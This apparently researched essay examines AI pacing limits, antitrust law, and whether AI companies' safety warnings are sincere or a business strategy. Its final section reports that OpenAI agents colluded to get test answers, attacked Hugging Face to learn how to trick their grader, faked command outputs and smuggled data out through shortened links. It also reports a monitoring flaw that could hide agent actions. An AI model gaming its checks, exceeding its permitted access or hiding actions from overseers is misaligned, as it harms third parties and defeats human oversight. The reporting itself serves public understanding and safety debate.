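|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 109 |
| Leader may improve by only 6 points a year | 106 | 109 |
| Both may improve by only 6 points a year | 106 | 101 |
| Both stop at 104 until they have safeguards; the leader needs 3 months and the follower 1 | 107.5 | 107.8 |
| The same, but the follower needs 12 months | 107.5 | 104 |

Without a limit, the follower would catch up after 15 months. If the limit covers only the leader, the follower catches up after seven and a half months. If it covers both, the follower never catches up while the limit lasts. Critics such as *The American Conservative* have reason to fear a limit on both, which keeps the follower behind without costing it any money. Such a limit does the most harm to the followers that were improving fastest.

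A rule tied to safeguards can help either the leader or the follower. If the leader publishes its methods and the follower can copy them in a month, the follower ends the year slightly ahead. If safeguards need a large team of specialists, the leader meets the requirement first and extends its lead. Stern's study of medical devices gives some reason to think followers can benefit, but older firms did better in Carpenter's model of regulators.

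In practice, a follower that trains on answers from a leader's model will slow down when the leader does, so limiting only the leader would close the gap less quickly. A leader could also keep buying chips and signing up customers during a slowdown, then move faster than anyone else when it ended. The waiting period in Amodei's November principles would allow this.

A purely voluntary slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would work poorly as a cartel. Open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's average, and their publishers could continue at full speed. The two companies would probably lose their public lead within a year or so, unless their competitors depended heavily on copying them. The leaders therefore have a strong reason to want everyone else bound as well. A company that feared an unsafe model from a follower would want the same thing, so the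 coverage of a proposed limit is better evidence of its effects than of anyone's motives.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei wanted to preserve America's lead, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A limit that binds American companies but not Chinese ones restricts only the leaders. If it came with tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, it might keep the American companies ahead.

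### A private agreement or a pace set by law

Private cartels often break down because each member gains by cheating. An AI company could quietly train faster than it had promised, and its rivals might not find out until it released the model. Embedded evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, and a law could punish it. People who want a slowdown for safety will see this enforcement as the main advantage of a law, while critics will see it as the main danger because it would preserve the leaders' ranking more reliably than any promise between them.

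Competition law treats a private agreement between companies differently from a request that the government pass a law. In the 1950s American railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the truckers sued them. The Supreme Court decided in 1961, in the *Noerr* case, that asking the government for a law does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the aim is to harm a competitor. The companies in *Buist* could therefore ask Congress to impose on everyone the same limit that they may not agree on privately. A startup held back by that law could not sue them under the Sherman Act for having asked.

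A law still has advantages for small firms over a private agreement. Legislators can hear from them before voting, exempt them, and change the limit if it does more harm than expected. Companies that negotiate privately have no duty to consider anyone else. But passing a law takes much longer than reaching a private agreement, and a government can misuse its control over the pace of research, as Anthropic might expect after its dispute with the Pentagon.

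The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, already offers an intermediate arrangement. It gives companies that make voluntary agreements a defence against antitrust claims if the government sponsors the agreement and supervises the talks. Companies used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI agreement would have to count as a matter of national defence, and officials would have more control than Amodei suggested when he wrote that the government need not take part. The process would also leave a record for companies that were not invited.

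For a company behind the leaders, the terms of an agreement would matter more than its legal form. A limit on only the leading companies would protect it. So would a stopping point set at the same level of ability for everyone, if the first company to pass had to publish its safeguards. A uniform speed limit would be the worst for it. The leaders could reasonably object to a limit on themselves alone if it let a less careful rival overtake them. They would have less reason to object to publishing their safeguards, which would shorten their lead but take away none of the time that Amodei says they need.

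## Whether companies' warnings about AI are a business strategy

A company that fears its own models and a company that wants protection from rivals could both ask Congress for the same law. The motive claim is that the leading AI companies warn of danger mostly to gain protection or publicity. David Sacks has argued this since October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued a broader version in September 2026.

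Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026) reports that Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery". HK01's *AI末日論｜「大空頭」炮轟AI巨頭！嘴喊人類存亡 心裏是估值算盤* gives his reasons. He doubts that large language models will become artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, so he sees nothing to slow down. He also thinks that open-source competitors are eroding the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, a reputation for dangerous technology supports the price at which the two companies hope to sell shares, and talk of extinction hides their weak growth.

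Burry's claim of weak growth doesn't fit Anthropic, whose revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August. His point about competition is stronger, since open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones. His doubts about the technology would matter most if they were right, but a model doesn't have to match people at everything to break into a company's servers. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that he hoped for a market crash that would stop both companies' share sales, and in 2025 his fund disclosed bets against the AI-related companies Nvidia and Palantir.

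### What a company gains by sounding afraid

A warning can help a company even if no law ever passes. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* explains that a company that calls its technology a possible threat to humanity is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Warnings about most dangerous products have no such benefit. A cigarette maker gains nothing by advertising lung cancer, because the harm is separate from what smokers pay for. In AI, the dangerous skill is often the one the customer wants, since a model that can break into a bank can also help the bank find weaknesses in its software.

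For example, when OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for special access to its models. This advice was useful to defenders and was also good advertising for OpenAI.

Some warnings have also proved excessive. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator built by researchers Amodei led, because it feared misuse. GPT-2 was already famous by the time OpenAI released the full model about nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

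Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares more recent warnings with Anthropic's business calendar. The company filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June 2026, and three days later Clark published an essay he co-wrote about AI that builds AI. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came out on 12 September, ten days before the company released its Claude Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an $81 billion offering, and Amodei's second essay followed 11 days later. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed the warnings around these events.

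Anthropic launches products and raises money often enough that some of its warnings will fall near one of these events by chance. Tech Trenches names five product launches or financing steps between the start of June and the end of November. Of the 183 days in those six months, 82 fell within 11 days of at least one of the five, so a warning on a random day had a 45 per cent chance of looking well timed. The chance of all three warnings looking well timed by luck was about 9 per cent, which makes the timing mildly suspicious. But the 11-day window is based on the dates themselves, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is, and counting the other models Anthropic released in those months would make a coincidence more likely.

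Critics also ask why people who fear AI keep building it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

Amodei answers that the danger depends on who builds AI and how carefully, so a careful company can reduce it by taking part. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when your company leads and only 60 per cent when another does, stopping unilaterally makes a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid, but every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one. Altman and Musk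 helped to found OpenAI partly because they worried about Google's lead. That added a competitor, and Amodei and several colleagues added another when they later left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public. Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because its work on safety made this an "ill-advised moment", and that it could handle safety questions more easily as a private company. Burry thought the delay strengthened the story that OpenAI's technology was extraordinarily powerful. But if selling shares and postponing the sale both count as evidence that the warnings are a business strategy, it is hard to see what either company could do to refute that theory.

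### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Amodei writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He was at Google when he and five co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed mostly mundane failures. In one example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess learns to cover the mess up. The paper calls this reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they tried to fool the program that marked their test.

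Altman wrote in February 2015, several months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He therefore could not have invented the danger to defend a market OpenAI already had, which is the simplest version of the claim that such warnings are a business strategy. Ambition could still have been a motive, because fear of AI in the wrong hands was one of the reasons he and his co-founders gave for starting OpenAI, and it helped them recruit.

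The idea that AI could be dangerous is also older than the industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, few respondents could have hoped to profit from a licensing law.

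Some employees have been willing to give up money over the issue. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He said he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the condition. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026, and NDTV reported that he did so before his shares vested. According to HK01's summary, he believed the two companies were gambling with humanity's fate.

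Resignations are good evidence of real fear inside the laboratories, but they do little to show that executives act on it, since people usually resign because they think the company is careless. Axios reported, in an article reposted by Ya Libnan, that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of this.

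The companies partly created this workforce by hiring people who were already worried. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He presents this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may well work. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire scarce engineers, a commercial benefit that doesn't depend on regulation.

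### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies give up little by warning about danger, so their sacrifices are a better test of sincerity. The table lists the main sacrifices of 2026. The dates and details of OpenAI's pauses come from its own statements and from reports by the Associated Press and Reuters.

| Step | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check | How it also helped the company |
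|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | The public could not use the model | Publicity, and less risk of blame for an attack |
| OpenAI paused training aimed at new products in August | Two weeks, and a longer wait for its largest planned run | Very little | Time to repair its security |
| Anthropic paused riskier training and outside cyber tests in August | Several weeks of that work | Very little | Time to repair its own test systems |
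| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Sales of a new flagship model | The model did not appear in October | It avoided selling an agent that exceeded its instructions |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | Only its statements, including one to investors | Better protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Up to 14 days per model, with exemptions | Nothing so far | A modest start on a wait it wants the law to impose on everyone |

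OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but any sensible company would have stopped to fix its systems after its agents had attacked another business. OpenAI wrote in July that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". That shows that the incident frightened its managers or that they expected lawsuits, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have slowed down without being caught. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

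Anthropic's six-week delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay mostly hurts Anthropic's position in that race, since the company could use the chips for something else in the meantime. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

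Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but Tech Trenches notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring heavy penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks for investors, while the essay a month later presented it as an example to the industry. Both descriptions can be true, but the company got more credit for a six-week delay after listing its shares than it had for holding Mythos back for four months.

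Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The rise only weakly supports that conclusion, because investors had known about the delay for a month and index funds had to buy the stock that day. The essay also proposed a law that investors might have expected to hold back Anthropic's rivals.

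The 14-day wait depends even more on trust. Anthropic will still use each new model for safety and security research during those two weeks, and it decides for itself which work counts as safety. The METR evaluators inside its offices could check the computing records and publish how often the company broke its rule. This would take little effort and would provide evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

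Mowshowitz, who admires some of these commitments but is also a critic of Anthropic, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because each has secrets to protect.

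### How much a warning should count

As Goble writes, a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist. If AI companies have a commercial motive to warn about AI, that only makes their warnings very weak evidence of how likely the danger is, so independent experts are a better source.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. It says that

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

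The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose a company's leaders would have a 70 per cent chance of believing in the danger if it were real and a 40 per cent chance if it were not, because sincere people make mistakes. Leaders who believe in the danger issue a warning 95 per cent of the time, and those who don't still issue one 80 per cent of the time because warnings are good for business.

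If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 90.5 per cent. If it isn't, the chance is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 86 per cent. A warning is therefore 1.05 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises your estimate of the probability that it is real from 20 to 21 per cent.

Now suppose the company delays a model at real cost. Leaders who believe in the danger would do this 50 per cent of the time, and leaders who don't believe in it would do so 5 per cent of the time. Finally, suppose investigators with no stake in the company look for signs of the danger. They find signs 60 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't.

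| What you learn | Likelihood ratio for the danger | Chance that the danger is real | Chance that the leaders believe in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 20 per cent | 46 per cent |
| The company issues a warning | 1.05 | 21 per cent | 50 per cent |
| The company accepts a costly delay | 1.6 | 28 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Independent investigators find signs of it | 6 | 60 per cent | 58 per cent |

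The costly delay makes it almost certain that the leaders are sincere, but it raises the estimate of the danger by only eight points, because sincere leaders can still be wrong. The independent finding is much better evidence about the danger than about the leaders' sincerity. Much of the argument between Sacks and Anthropic is about sincerity, which on these numbers is less useful than direct evidence of the danger for deciding whether a law is necessary.

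On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other. They have similar incentives and read many of the same studies, so their three statements are much weaker evidence of danger than three independent ones would be. Reassurance from an interested party is weak evidence too. Burry would probably call the danger exaggerated whether or not it was, and so would a company that wanted to avoid regulation.

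A company's warning counts for more if outsiders can check it. Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Experts pointed out that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing, but cryptographers were still worried enough to form an emergency review group. They could judge the mathematics without trusting Anthropic or considering why it had published.

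METR has also reported measurements that support Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Tech Trenches, it reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't examine it properly.

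### What outsiders found in the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, reported it before anyone knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and that it did not know which model had powered the system. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and told the police. The company also mentioned that it had used an open model for its investigation because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but that gives it no reason to invent a break-in.

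OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which relies on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI conceded in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). A company seeking flattering publicity would be unlikely to reveal that it couldn't supervise its own tests.

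OpenAI let three researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 shared tips on an improvised message board, and within four hours they had found a way to generate the answer to any task. They then reasoned that an automatic marker might fail them for cheating. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the marker worked so they could trick it.

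This corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the models had broken in to steal the test's answers. The difference matters because an agent that already has the answers and attacks another company to hide how it got them is harder to contain than one that is only trying to get the answers. In more than 7 per cent of the records, the investigators also found fake outputs that made it look as though the agents had run a different command from the one they actually ran. But they rarely saw the agents trying to deceive people.

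The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set its terms, restricted it to one week of activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers needed AI to help read the records, and used models similar to the ones that had misbehaved. METR's chief scientist called the AI's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' excuses. METR also depends on the companies for access, as described earlier.

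Engineers at a startup called Parse and five other researchers found nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's AI agents had created between 9 and 13 July to smuggle information out. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that Parse found them by searching public links, and that OpenAI called the activity consistent with what it was already investigating. Parse gained publicity from the report, but anyone with the same links could check its work.

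Hugging Face, METR and Parse each had different information, and all three support the claim that current models can escape from a test and attack a real company. The attack is very strong evidence for that narrow claim, because it could hardly have happened if models lacked the ability. Readers can accept the claim without trusting OpenAI's motives.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could one day escape human control altogether. OpenAI had told the models to practise hacking, removed some of their safeguards and set them tasks that may have been impossible, so a critic can reasonably blame careless management. If such an incident is twice as likely when the larger danger is real as when it isn't, someone who put the chance of that danger at 20 per cent should raise it to 33 per cent. Anyone who thinks careless companies would produce incidents like this either way should raise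 it by less.

Other incidents are harder to assess because outsiders learn of them mainly from the companies. METR had already documented dozens across all the major developers, and The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Even when outsiders are given access, the public may not see everything they find. In a separate trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
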